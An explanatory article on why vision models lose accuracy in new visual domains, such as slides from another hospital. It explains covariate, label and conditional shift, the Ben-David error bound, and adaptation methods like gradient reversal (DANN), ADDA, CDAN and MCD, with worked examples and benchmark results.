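# Adversarial domain adaptation and synthetic training data for vision models in new visual domains

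## What a visual domain is and why models fail in a new one

A computer vision model learns from images collected in particular places with particular equipment. It is often less accurate on images from other sources, such as slides from another hospital's scanner, roads in another country, or photographs when it was trained on computer renderings. Researchers call each such family of images, together with the correct labels, a domain. Methods for making a model work outside the domain of its training images are called domain adaptation and domain generalisation.

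Tumour detection is a well-measured case. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark of ten datasets in which training and test data differ in realistic ways. One dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains small square patches cut from lymph-node slides from five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. A standard network trained on three of the hospitals was right on 93.2% of held-out patches from those hospitals, but on only 70.3% of patches from a hospital outside the training set. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that tumour and healthy patches are equally common in both test sets, so guessing would score 50%. The model therefore lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when the hospital changed.

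The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides, and Koh and colleagues found that accuracy at the new hospital varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, repeated the training and got 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, against 78.7% and 67.3% at the two others. They also chose their final model more strictly, using only images from the training hospitals, whereas Koh and colleagues used labelled images from one of the other two hospitals to choose theirs. Koh and colleagues also note that the new hospital's slides may be harder. But when they moved one of the ten test slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose clearly, so harder slides alone do not explain the gap.

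The hospitals differ in mundane ways, such as the staining protocols and scanner types listed in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026). Large pretrained networks, which pathologists now use as a starting point for many classifiers, have not removed the problem. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026), a classifier built on one such network, UNI, had to identify how a laboratory had preserved its tissue. It reached 89% accuracy on test slides from its own site and 81% on slides from a different scanner by the same maker, but 56% and 50% on slides from two other makers' scanners. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tests whether models can pick which of two tissue images matches a reference. Pathology networks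 scored 63–69% when all the images came from one institution and 18–44% when the matching image came from another. Random guessing would score 50%, which suggests that these networks' features depend heavily on where a slide was made. General multimodal language models' scores fell less on the same test.

Not every change of domain reduces a model's accuracy. Koh and colleagues selected their datasets for large drops in accuracy and left out others where the change made no appreciable difference, such as object recognition in driving scenes from different locations.

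### Three kinds of shift

The domain that supplies the labelled training data is the source domain, and the domain in which the model must work is the target domain. Domain shift is any difference between the two. To say what kind of difference, it helps to write x for an image, y for its label, and p(x, y) for how often each combination occurs. This joint distribution splits up in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

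Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the mix of images, while p(y | x), the right label for any given image, stays the same. It occurs when a bird classifier trained on photographs from garden feeders is used on photographs taken in woodland. The images differ, but the correct label for a picture of a robin is "robin" in both settings.

Under label shift, the class frequencies, p(y), change while the members of each class look the same. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of tumour patches and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. If half of all patches contain tumour, nine out of ten flagged patches are tumour. In a screening programme with the same scanner and stain, where one patch in a hundred contains tumour, the classifier is just as accurate on each class, but only about one flagged patch in twelve is tumour.

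Conditional shift is a change in p(x | y), in what the members of a class look like. Tumour cells that come out pale violet under one laboratory's stain and dark purple under another's are an example. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, use the term in this sense and apply it to features as well, that is, to the numbers that a network computes from an image before it assigns a label. (Some other authors use the same name for a change in p(y | x).)

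Because the two factorisations describe the same distribution, the kinds of shift can overlap. In the Camelyon17 test the classes are balanced on both sides, so label shift cannot explain the drop. The appearance of the classes has changed, which is conditional shift. If a pathologist would give any patch the same label regardless of its hospital, the change is also covariate shift.

### What the developer has from the target domain

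A developer's options for handling a domain shift depend on what data is available from the target domain. If there are labelled target images, developers usually fine-tune the source model, which means they continue training it on those images. But labels are expensive, and in medicine they take up a specialist's time. A new hospital can often provide thousands of slides but nobody to annotate them. Developers can then train on labelled source images together with the unlabelled target images, which is called unsupervised domain adaptation. Sometimes there are no target images, because the hospital has not yet bought the software or the robot has not yet left the laboratory. Training a model for a target domain without any images from it is called domain generalisation.

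Adversarial domain adaptation, which trains a network against a classifier that tries to tell the source and target domains apart, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on target images, both need unlabelled target images. Recomposing the training images by putting their objects in front of other backgrounds needs no target images, but it assumes that the background will change and the objects will not. Domain randomisation, which varies the textures, lighting and camera of synthetic images at random, can also do without target images, but someone has to choose ranges wide enough to cover the real world. So each approach requires either images of the target domain or assumptions about it in advance. The boundary between labelled and unlabelled settings is also less firm in practice, since a developer who uses a few labelled target images only to choose between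 two finished models has left the unlabelled setting.

### An upper limit on the target error

When can a model trained on source labels be expected to work in the target domain? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, answered with an inequality that underlies much of the later work on adaptation. It concerns problems with two classes. Let H be the set of classifiers that a training procedure can choose from, h any one of them, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) its error rates in the source and target domains. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

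ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ* + 4 √[ (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ]

In words, the target error is at most the source error, plus half the divergence between the domains, plus the joint error of the best single classifier, plus a term for the limited size of the samples.

The divergence d(S, T), called the HΔH-divergence in full, compares images without using their labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions for any pair. The joint error λ*, which Ben-David and colleagues write without the star, is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that a single classifier in H achieves. In the last term, m is the number of unlabelled images from each domain, and v is the VC dimension of H, which measures its richness as the largest number of points that classifiers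 in H can label in every possible way.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target images. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source images by at most ½ d(S, T). Their rate of disagreement on source images is at most the sum of their source errors. Since λ* is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the target error of h is at most ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*. The sampling term is added because d(S, T) has to be estimated from a finite number of images.

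A developer can observe the source error directly and roughly estimate the divergence from unlabelled images, but cannot compute λ* without target labels, because one of its two parts is an error rate in the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that with enough labelled target data to estimate this error well, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. For their own experiments on product reviews, they argued that λ* was negligible because words of praise are much the same for books and kitchenware. There is no general guarantee that λ* is small for images. If a shade of purple marks tumour under one hospital's stain and healthy tissue under another's, no rule based on colour is right for both hospitals, and λ* is large for any set of classifiers that use only colour. A developer could not detect this problem from the unlabelled slides.

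The inequality does not predict actual error rates either. The review experiments used classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled documents per domain. With 5,000 documents, the sampling term alone is nearly 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues say that they have too little data for meaningful numbers, and they use the inequality for the general relationship it describes. Source domains that appeared more distant did give higher target errors, as the theory suggests.

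They also extended the analysis to the case where some target labels exist, and asked how much weight these should get against the source labels. In a worked example close to their experiments, once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, it is best to discard all the source data, however plentiful. With fewer, a mixture is usually better. The threshold is specific to their classifier and pair of domains, but it shows why adaptation matters mainly when target labels are scarce.

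### Measuring the distance with a domain classifier

Computing the divergence exactly is intractable for most useful sets of classifiers. A practical substitute is to turn the comparison of domains into a classification task of its own. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the recipe. Label every source image 0 and every target image 1, train a classifier on part of this new dataset to tell the two apart, and measure its error ε on the rest. The proxy distance is then

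2(1 − 2ε)

With equal numbers of images from each domain, a domain classifier that guesses at random has ε = 0.5, and the distance is 2(1 − 1) = 0. If it is wrong on a quarter of the images, ε = 0.25 and the distance is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1. A classifier that makes no errors has ε = 0 and gives the maximum distance of 2. Half of that maximum is 1, so the inequality places no limit on the target error when the domains are perfectly separable.

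Ben-David and colleagues point out that an estimate of this kind is a lower bound on the divergence in their theorem, so a low value may only mean that the domain classifier was too weak to find the difference. A high value does not necessarily mean that a model will perform worse in the new domain. If one hospital's scanner prints a small logo in the corner of each image, a domain classifier can separate the domains perfectly, but the logo does not affect a tumour classifier that ignores the corners.

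A domain classifier can also help locate a failure. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) tests classifiers developed on BRACS, a public collection of breast slides, at an outside hospital. Their specificity in triage, the share of negative slides they correctly clear, fell from 0.48–0.53 to 0.00–0.07, so nearly every negative slide raised an alarm. A domain classifier trained on single patches gave the direction in feature space that separates the hospital from BRACS, and the features of benign slides had moved almost exactly along it (a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). This is conditional shift in features, and it moved benign slides towards the features that trigger an alarm. Resetting the alarm threshold on 100 local slides did not restore the intended operating point, though the classifiers kept their ability to rank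 the hospital's slides in decisions that involved malignancy.

Ganin and colleagues moved from measuring the distance to reducing it. They used a technique called gradient reversal to train a network's features so that the domain classifier could not tell the domains apart. This addresses the source error and the divergence in the inequality, but λ* remains unobserved.

### Generative models and the word "adversarial"

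Work on new domains often uses two kinds of image generator. One is the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into images, with a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The two networks train against each other, so the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

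A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, without such an opponent. During training, random noise is added to real images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes noise over many small steps, often guided by a written description.

The discriminator of a generative adversarial network and the domain classifier of Ganin and colleagues both learn to separate two sets of examples while another network learns to make them inseparable. Zhao and colleagues describe the adaptation version as a zero-sum game between two players. The word "adversarial" in "adversarial domain adaptation" refers to this contest during training. In computer security and robustness research, an adversarial example is instead an input that someone has deliberately altered, often by an amount too small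 to notice, to make a model err. Training against a domain classifier is not a defence against such inputs, and a network that works well when moved from one hospital to another may still be easy to mislead with a few altered pixels.

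## Digits and office objects: adapting with a domain classifier and gradient reversal

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced gradient reversal, with experiments on digits, traffic signs and office objects. A longer 2015 paper by Ganin and colleagues gave more theory and new measurements, and called the result a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

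The network has three parts. A feature extractor computes an image's features, and a label predictor turns them into a probability for each class. Together they form an ordinary image classifier. The third part, the domain classifier, receives the same features and outputs the probability that the image came from the target domain. The domain classifier is used only during training, so the finished model is no larger or slower than the source-only model, the baseline trained on source data without adaptation.

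Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The label loss L_y is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: 0.22 if that probability is 0.8, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The domain loss L_d is the same quantity for the image's true domain. A domain classifier that answers 0.5 for every image has a domain loss of 0.69, the value for guessing. The two losses form one objective:

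E = mean L_y (source) − λ [mean L_d (source) + mean L_d (target)]

Training adjusts the feature extractor and label predictor to minimize E, and the domain classifier to maximize it. Because the domain classifier's loss enters E with a minus sign, maximizing E lowers that loss. The weight λ sets how strongly the domain classifier influences the features. The objective uses no target labels.

### One training step

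Ganin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images, half from each domain. All 128 pass through the feature extractor. The label loss uses only the 64 source images, which have labels, while the domain loss uses all 128, because every image's domain is known. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, then runs through the network from the outputs towards the input. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased, so ordinary training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction.

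The gradients of both losses reach the feature extractor. If it followed both in the ordinary way, its features would become more useful for predicting labels and also more useful for telling the domains apart, which would defeat the purpose. The gradient reversal layer prevents this. It sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier and has no weights of its own. Forwards, it passes the features on unchanged. Backwards, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. (In the 2015 formulation the layer multiplies by −1 and λ stands in the loss, with the same effect on the features.) The domain classifier lies beyond the layer, so it receives its gradient with the normal sign and keeps improving. With θ for the weights of each part and μ for the size of the step, the updates are:

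- Feature extractor: θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)
- Label predictor: θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y
- Domain classifier: θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

Suppose one weight in the feature extractor has a label gradient of 0.30 and a domain gradient of 0.20, and λ is 0.5. The net gradient is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, so with μ = 0.01 the weight falls by 0.002. Label training alone would have lowered it by 0.003, and adding the domain gradient instead of subtracting it would have lowered it by 0.004. If a second weight has a label gradient of 0.05 and the same domain gradient, its net gradient is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. This weight rises, although the label loss alone would have lowered it. The change slightly reduces source accuracy but makes the domains harder to distinguish.

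In the image experiments λ grows during training. If p is the share of training already done, then

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

This is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. It starts low because an untrained domain classifier produces mostly noise, and reversing noise does not help the features. The domain classifier trains at full strength from the first step, so that it learns as fast as the label predictor. Ganin and colleagues did not tune this schedule, and they describe their choice of domain classifier, two or three plain layers, as arbitrary.

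The reversal layer is practical because it lets the feature extractor and the domain classifier train against each other in a single ordinary training run. A developer can add it with a few lines of code to almost any network that learns by backpropagation.

### Accuracy on digits and signs

Four of the experiments use small images. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits on a plain background. Ganin and colleagues made a target domain from it, MNIST-M, by blending the digits with patches of colour photographs, so each digit appears as a region where the photograph's colours change. People can still read the digits easily. SVHN contains house numbers from Street View, often blurred and with neighbouring digits in the frame. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Two source domains are synthetic: about 500,000 images of numbers in Windows fonts, and 100,000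 artificial traffic signs.

| Source and target | Source-only | Adapted | Trained with target labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% | 55.8% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% | 79.7% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% | 42.6% |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% | 46.4% |

The fourth column gives the accuracy of a network trained on labelled target images, which serves as a practical ceiling. For MNIST-M, Ganin and colleagues report closing 52.9% of the gap, but their accuracies give (76.66 − 52.25) / (95.96 − 52.25) = 55.8%.

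They compared these results with subspace alignment, an older method that lines up the main directions of variation in the source and target features. They chose its most important setting using the target test results, which gave it an unfair advantage. It still gained less than 5 points on every pair except the synthetic numbers, where it lost slightly.

The gains depend on the source-only baseline, so they are less certain than two decimal places imply. In the 2014 paper, the source-only model scored 74.00% on traffic signs and the adapted model 88.66%. A year later, the adapted model's accuracy was within 0.01 points of that figure, but the baseline had risen by 5 points, so the gain shrank from 14.7 to 9.7 points. For SVHN to MNIST, the baseline fell from 59.19% to 54.90%, and the gain grew from 11.9 to 19.0 points.

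Ganin and colleagues also added 430 labelled photographs of signs from the target domain, ten per class, to the synthetic images. Validation error was lowest when the network used all of these together with the unlabelled photographs, a result they call preliminary. They also tested domain-adversarial training on matching pictures of the same pedestrian from two cameras. It improved accuracy across eight pairs of datasets, most clearly for pairs that included the least similar dataset.

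### Where adaptation failed

The method failed in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN. A network trained on MNIST classified about 25% of the house-number digits correctly, compared with about 10% for random guessing, and adaptation did not improve its accuracy. Ganin and colleagues knew of no unsupervised method that worked for this pair.

Their explanation is that SVHN is more varied than MNIST. A network trained on SVHN has to cope with many colours and backgrounds, and its features also suit plain handwritten digits. Before adaptation, the features of the two domains already overlapped considerably in that network, but they lay far apart in the network trained on MNIST. Ganin and colleagues say only that this difference "probably explains" the result, and they did not test the explanation separately. It does fit how the method works. If the features for a house number contain little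 information about which digit it shows, moving them closer to the MNIST features does not supply that information.

A network trained on the synthetic numbers scored 86.74% on SVHN without adaptation, over 60 points more than the network trained on MNIST, though the two networks differed in more than their source images. Adaptation then added 4.35 points. Ganin and colleagues had varied the position, rotation, colours and blur of the synthetic numbers, choosing the amounts of variation by hand to imitate SVHN. The high baseline therefore depends on knowledge of the target domain that they applied before adaptation. The main remaining difference between the synthetic and real images was the clutter in the background of real house numbers.

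### Office objects and the problem of when to stop

The Office dataset contains 31 kinds of object in three domains: product pictures from Amazon, photographs from a digital SLR camera, and webcam images. The largest domain has only 2,817 images, so Ganin and colleagues started from AlexNet, a network pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Adaptation raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% when moving from Amazon to webcam images. Accuracy was already high for the other two pairs, and rose from 96.1% to 96.4% from the SLR camera to the webcam and from 97.8% to 99.2% in the other direction. Ganin and colleagues do not report an upper bound from training on target labels for this dataset.

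The unlabelled webcam images used in training were also the test images. The 73.0% accuracy is therefore for pictures the network had already adapted to, and does not directly measure accuracy on new pictures from the same webcam. The traffic-sign test was stricter because Ganin and colleagues adapted the network on 31,367 photographs and tested it on the rest.

On all three Office pairs, target accuracy began to slip late in training while source accuracy was still rising. Adaptation reduced this decline, which was much larger with the domain classifier switched off. A developer without target labels could not see the decline. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest monitoring the label error on held-out source images and the domain classifier's error, neither of which requires target labels. In their experience, adaptation went well when the first was low and the second was high.

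The proxy distance between two domains, which is small when a domain classifier often confuses them, is an imperfect guide to how well a model will adapt. Ganin and colleagues measured it on features from product reviews. Domain-adversarial training reduced the distance, as intended. But mSDA, an earlier method that learns features by reconstructing corrupted inputs, increased it and still helped classifiers work on new kinds of product.

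### ADDA: a separate encoder for the target

DANN sends both domains through the same feature extractor. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, argued that this makes training difficult, since one set of weights has to handle two kinds of image. Their method, ADDA, gives each domain its own feature extractor, or encoder, and trains in stages:

1. Train a source encoder and a label predictor on labelled source images, then freeze them.
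2. Copy the source encoder's weights into a new target encoder.
3. Train a domain classifier to separate the two encoders' features, and train the target encoder to make its features look like source features.
4. For new target images, combine the target encoder with the original label predictor.

Copying the source encoder's weights in the second stage is important because, without labels or shared weights, the target encoder could place its 3s where the source encoder puts 8s, and the domain classifier could not detect the error. The copy makes this error less likely but does not rule it out.

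ADDA also replaces the reversed loss. Early in training the domain classifier often becomes nearly perfect, and the reversed gradient then almost vanishes. If the classifier gives a target image a probability of 0.01 of coming from the source, the reversed gradient at the classifier's output has a size of 0.01. ADDA instead trains the target encoder as if the correct answer for that image were "source", which gives a gradient in the same direction but with a size of 0.99. Ganin and Lempitsky had tried a loss of this kind and found no significant improvement, so this change may matter less than the separate encoders.

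ADDA did much better than gradient reversal in transfers between MNIST and USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. From MNIST to USPS, the source-only model scored 75.2%, gradient reversal 77.1% and ADDA 89.4%. From USPS to MNIST, the scores were 57.1%, 73.0% and 90.1%. On the harder transfer from SVHN to MNIST, ADDA's lead was small, 76.0% against 73.9%, with a spread of 1.8 points between its runs.

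Tzeng and colleagues also adapted a network from colour photographs to depth images, in which each pixel records distance. They used 2,186 labelled colour crops and 2,401 unlabelled depth crops of 19 kinds of household object. Adaptation raised accuracy on the depth images from 13.9% to 21.1%, compared with 46.8% for a network trained on labelled depth images. Accuracy rose most for counters, from 2.9% to 44.7%, but it stayed at 0% for three classes and fell for pillows and nightstands. They describe the overall figures as averages over classes, but the per-class results for the network trained on labelled depth images reproduce 46.8% only as the share of all crops classified correctly. If the other two figures were calculated the same way, the adapted network was still less accurate than always answering "chair", which would be right for 25% of the crops.

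### CDAN: comparing images of the same predicted class

A domain classifier that receives only features can miss a match between the wrong classes, such as target mugs aligned with source staplers. In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) therefore gave it the label predictor's output as well. Their method, CDAN, multiplies every feature by every class probability. If an image has the features (2, 1) and the network gives it a probability of 0.9 for "mug" and 0.1 for "stapler", the domain classifier receives (1.8, 0.9) in the positions for mugs and (0.2, 0.1) in the positions for staplers. It thus compares source mugs mainly with target images that the network classifies as mugs. Placing the probabilities next to the features worked poorly in their tests because it does not link the features to the class probabilities.

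The list of products becomes very long when there are many features and classes. If it would exceed 4,096 entries, CDAN approximates it with a shorter list built from fixed random combinations of the features and of the probabilities.

The method depends on predictions for target images, some of which are wrong. A variant, CDAN+E, gives each image the weight 1 + e^(−H) in the domain loss, where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. A completely certain prediction has H = 0 and a weight of 2, while a prediction spread evenly over 31 classes has a weight of 1 + 1/31, or about 1.03. The most uncertain images therefore count about half as much as certain ones. The weighting does not protect against confident mistakes. If the network confidently classifies a target mug as a stapler, the mug is matched with the source staplers at full weight.

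Long and colleagues tested the methods on all six pairs of Office domains with ResNet-50, a deeper pretrained network. The source-only model averaged 76.1%, DANN 82.2%, ADDA 82.9% and CDAN+E 87.7%. From Amazon to Webcam, CDAN+E reached 94.1% and DANN 82.0%. CDAN+E's advantage almost disappeared when adapting from Webcam to Amazon, where it scored 69.3% and ADDA 68.9%. The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of method, since ResNet-50 without adaptation scored higher on average than AlexNet with DANN (74.3%). On Office-Home, which has 65 classes and four very different domains, CDAN+E averaged 65.8% and DANN 57.6%. Long and colleagues suggest that aligning domains without regard to class does more harm when there are more classes to confuse.

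### MCD: two classifiers that disagree

Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, removed the domain classifier. Their method, MCD, puts two label predictors with different starting weights on top of one feature extractor. Training repeats three steps. First, all parts learn to classify the source images. Then the feature extractor stays fixed while the two predictors learn to disagree as much as possible on target images while still classifying the source images correctly. Finally, the predictors stay fixed and the feature extractor learns to make them agree again. Saito and colleagues repeated the last step two to four times per batch.

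Disagreement is the average absolute difference between the two predictors' class probabilities. If one predictor gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.3, 0.7), the disagreement is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. Two predictors that are both right on the source images can disagree strongly only about images whose features lie away from the source features, often near a boundary between classes. The last step moves the features of these images towards regions where the predictors agree. This closely follows the inequality of Ben-David and colleagues, in which the divergence is also defined by the disagreement between two classifiers. However, both predictors can still agree on the wrong class.

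Saito and colleagues tested DANN and MCD on VisDA, with 152,397 renderings of three-dimensional models as the source and 55,388 real photographs as the target, in 12 classes. The source-only model had an average accuracy of 52.4%, DANN 57.4% and MCD 71.9%. DANN was less accurate than the source-only model in five classes, including plants, where accuracy fell from 81.0% to 51.9%, and cars, where it fell from 59.1% to 44.3%. Saito and colleagues say that MCD beat the source-only model in every class, but in their results this is true only of the version that repeats the last step four times. With two repetitions MCD was slightly worse on trains, and with three it was worse on bicycles and plants.

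All three successors report results from SVHN to MNIST, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Method | Reported by | Source-only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal, first version | Ganin and Lempitsky | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| Gradient reversal, second version | Ganin and colleagues | 54.9% | 73.9% |
| ADDA | Tzeng and colleagues | 60.1% | 76.0% |
| CDAN+E | Long and colleagues | not given | 89.2% |
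| MCD | Saito and colleagues | 67.1% | 96.2% |

The baselines differ by as much as 12 points, so the last column does not measure the adaptation methods alone. Saito and colleagues, for instance, added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, to every layer, and compared their result with the 71.1% from 2014, which came from a network with a much weaker baseline. MCD's gain of 29 points over its own baseline is still by far the largest in the table. Tuning also differs between the papers. Saito and colleagues say they used no validation images to tune MCD, and they mark the 2014 gradient reversal results as having relied on a few labelled target images.

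### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CDAN, sometimes on data very different from photographs. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sound recordings from different devices, and *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) applies it to data from quantum systems. Both multiply features by predicted probabilities, as in the 2017 design. The acoustic paper also uses the fixed random layer that shortens the list of products, and the quantum paper uses the entropy weighting. The quantum paper gives the same reason as Long and colleagues for preferring CDAN to DANN, namely that matching overall distributions can be insufficient when the data form several clusters.

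All the methods so far need the source images during adaptation, but a hospital that buys a tumour classifier may receive the network without the patient slides it was trained on. Source-free adaptation uses only the trained model and unlabelled target images. An early method, SHOT, comes from *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) and its extended version, *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020). It freezes the label predictor and retrains the feature extractor so that each target image gets a confident prediction while the predictions as a whole stay spread over the classes. Without the second condition, the network could confidently assign every image to the same class. That condition can cause errors, though, if one class dominates the target domain. SHOT also trains on pseudo-labels, which are the model's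 own predictions treated as true labels. Recent source-free methods change the training signal. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation by Optimizing Batch-Wise Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses a single loss term to align the predictions of images according to their neighbourhoods. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Assistant Domains Transformer for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, argue that mainstream source-free methods still handle hard images badly and remain biased by the domain. To counter this, they build additional feature representations from a network's intermediate layers.

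## A one-dimensional example: why matched features can still give wrong labels

Gradient reversal and the methods that followed it train a network to make few errors on source images and to produce target features that resemble source features. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which a network achieves both goals perfectly but mislabels every target point. Each "image" in the example is a single number.

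Source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. A classifier that assigns 1 to numbers between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 to all others, makes no errors in either domain.

Now let the feature extractor add 1 to negative numbers and subtract 1 from positive ones. The features of both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no domain classifier can do better than guessing. Four points show what has happened to the labels:

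| Point | Domain | Feature | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Source | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Target | 0.2 | 1 |
| −0.3 | Source | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1.7 | Target | 0.7 | 0 |

The label predictor receives only the feature. If it predicts 0 at 0.2, it is correct for the source point −0.8 and wrong for the target point 1.2, and predicting 1 reverses this. The same holds at every feature value, so the source and target errors of any label predictor add up to 1. Training on source labels pushes the source error to 0 and therefore the target error to 1.

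A different feature extractor would have worked. Suppose it still adds 1 to source points but replaces each target point x with 2 − x. The target points 1.2 and 1.7 become 0.8 and 0.3, the features of both domains again fill the interval evenly, and the rule "answer 1 above 1/2" is right everywhere. Both extractors allow zero source error and perfect alignment, so the training objective doesn't favor the good one, and telling them apart would require target labels.

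The example is consistent with the inequality of Ben-David and colleagues, in which the target error is at most the source error plus half the divergence plus λ*, the joint error of the best single classifier. Take classifiers that answer 1 inside one interval and 0 outside it. On the original points λ* is 0, but half the divergence is 1, because two such classifiers can agree on every source point and disagree on every target point. After the first extractor, the divergence is 0 and λ* is 1. With zero source error, the bound on target error is 1 in both cases, which holds for any classifier. Alignment has only reduced half the divergence, which a developer can estimate, by 1 and increased λ*, which the developer cannot estimate, by the same amount.

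Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces λ* with the rate at which the correct source rule and the correct target rule disagree. That rate is zero under covariate shift, when the right label for a given image is the same in both domains. But covariate shift in images does not guarantee covariate shift in features. In the example, the two rules never disagree on the original points because no number occurs in both domains, but they disagree at every feature value after alignment.

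The construction proves that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) creates a milder version with photographs of faces, where the task is to recognise a smile. The researchers chose the images so that a slightly open mouth, which they call a label-flipping feature, has a different relation to smiling in the target domain than in the last of several source domains. Smiles are equally common in both domains, so a developer could not detect the problem from class frequencies alone. JointDIP, one of the methods they tested, remained accurate, but the researchers had arranged the shift themselves.

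### When the classes are not equally common

Label shift, a change in class frequencies, creates a more ordinary conflict between alignment and accuracy. Suppose half of the source images and 90% of the target images are positive, the source and target feature distributions match perfectly, and the classifier makes no source errors. The classifier then predicts "positive" for half of the source images and therefore for half of the target images. Of 1,000 target images, 900 are positive, but the classifier predicts "positive" for only 500. Even if all 500 predictions are correct, it misses 400 positives, so at least 40% of its target predictions are wrong.

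Accepting some source errors does not reduce the combined error. A classifier that predicted "positive" for 70% of the images would be wrong on at least 20% in each domain, so the two error rates would still add up to at least 40%. If each class looks the same in both domains, a source-only model with no source errors could have classified the target perfectly, so alignment causes all of the errors here.

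Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound for two classes. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. To compute it, take the average M of the two distributions P and Q, and then

d_JS(P, Q)² = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm (here to base 2) of the ratio between two probabilities. The bound is

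ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)]²

The lower bound holds if both domains share one label predictor that uses only the image's features, and if the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. For label frequencies of 50% and 90%, the squared label distance is 0.147. If the features match perfectly, the bound implies a joint error of at least about 7%, far below the 40% from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. In their one-dimensional example, both distances are 0, so the lower bound is 0 although the joint error is 1.

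The bound also covers separate encoders for the two domains, as in ADDA, so using them does not avoid the problem. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to any number of classes and to CDAN.

To look for this effect in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on four transfers between the digit datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly fell while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the decline to differences in digit frequencies between the datasets. But these frequencies differ so little between MNIST and USPS that the theorem's lower bound on the joint error is well under 1%, which is too weak to show that they caused the decline.

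### Partial overlap and lost information

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath argued in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) that matching distributions is often stricter than necessary. If every kind of target image also occurs in the source domain, source labels already cover the target, even when the frequencies differ. A developer can train on the source images alone, or give more weight to the kinds of source image that are common in the target. Forcing the two distributions to be equal can then only introduce errors.

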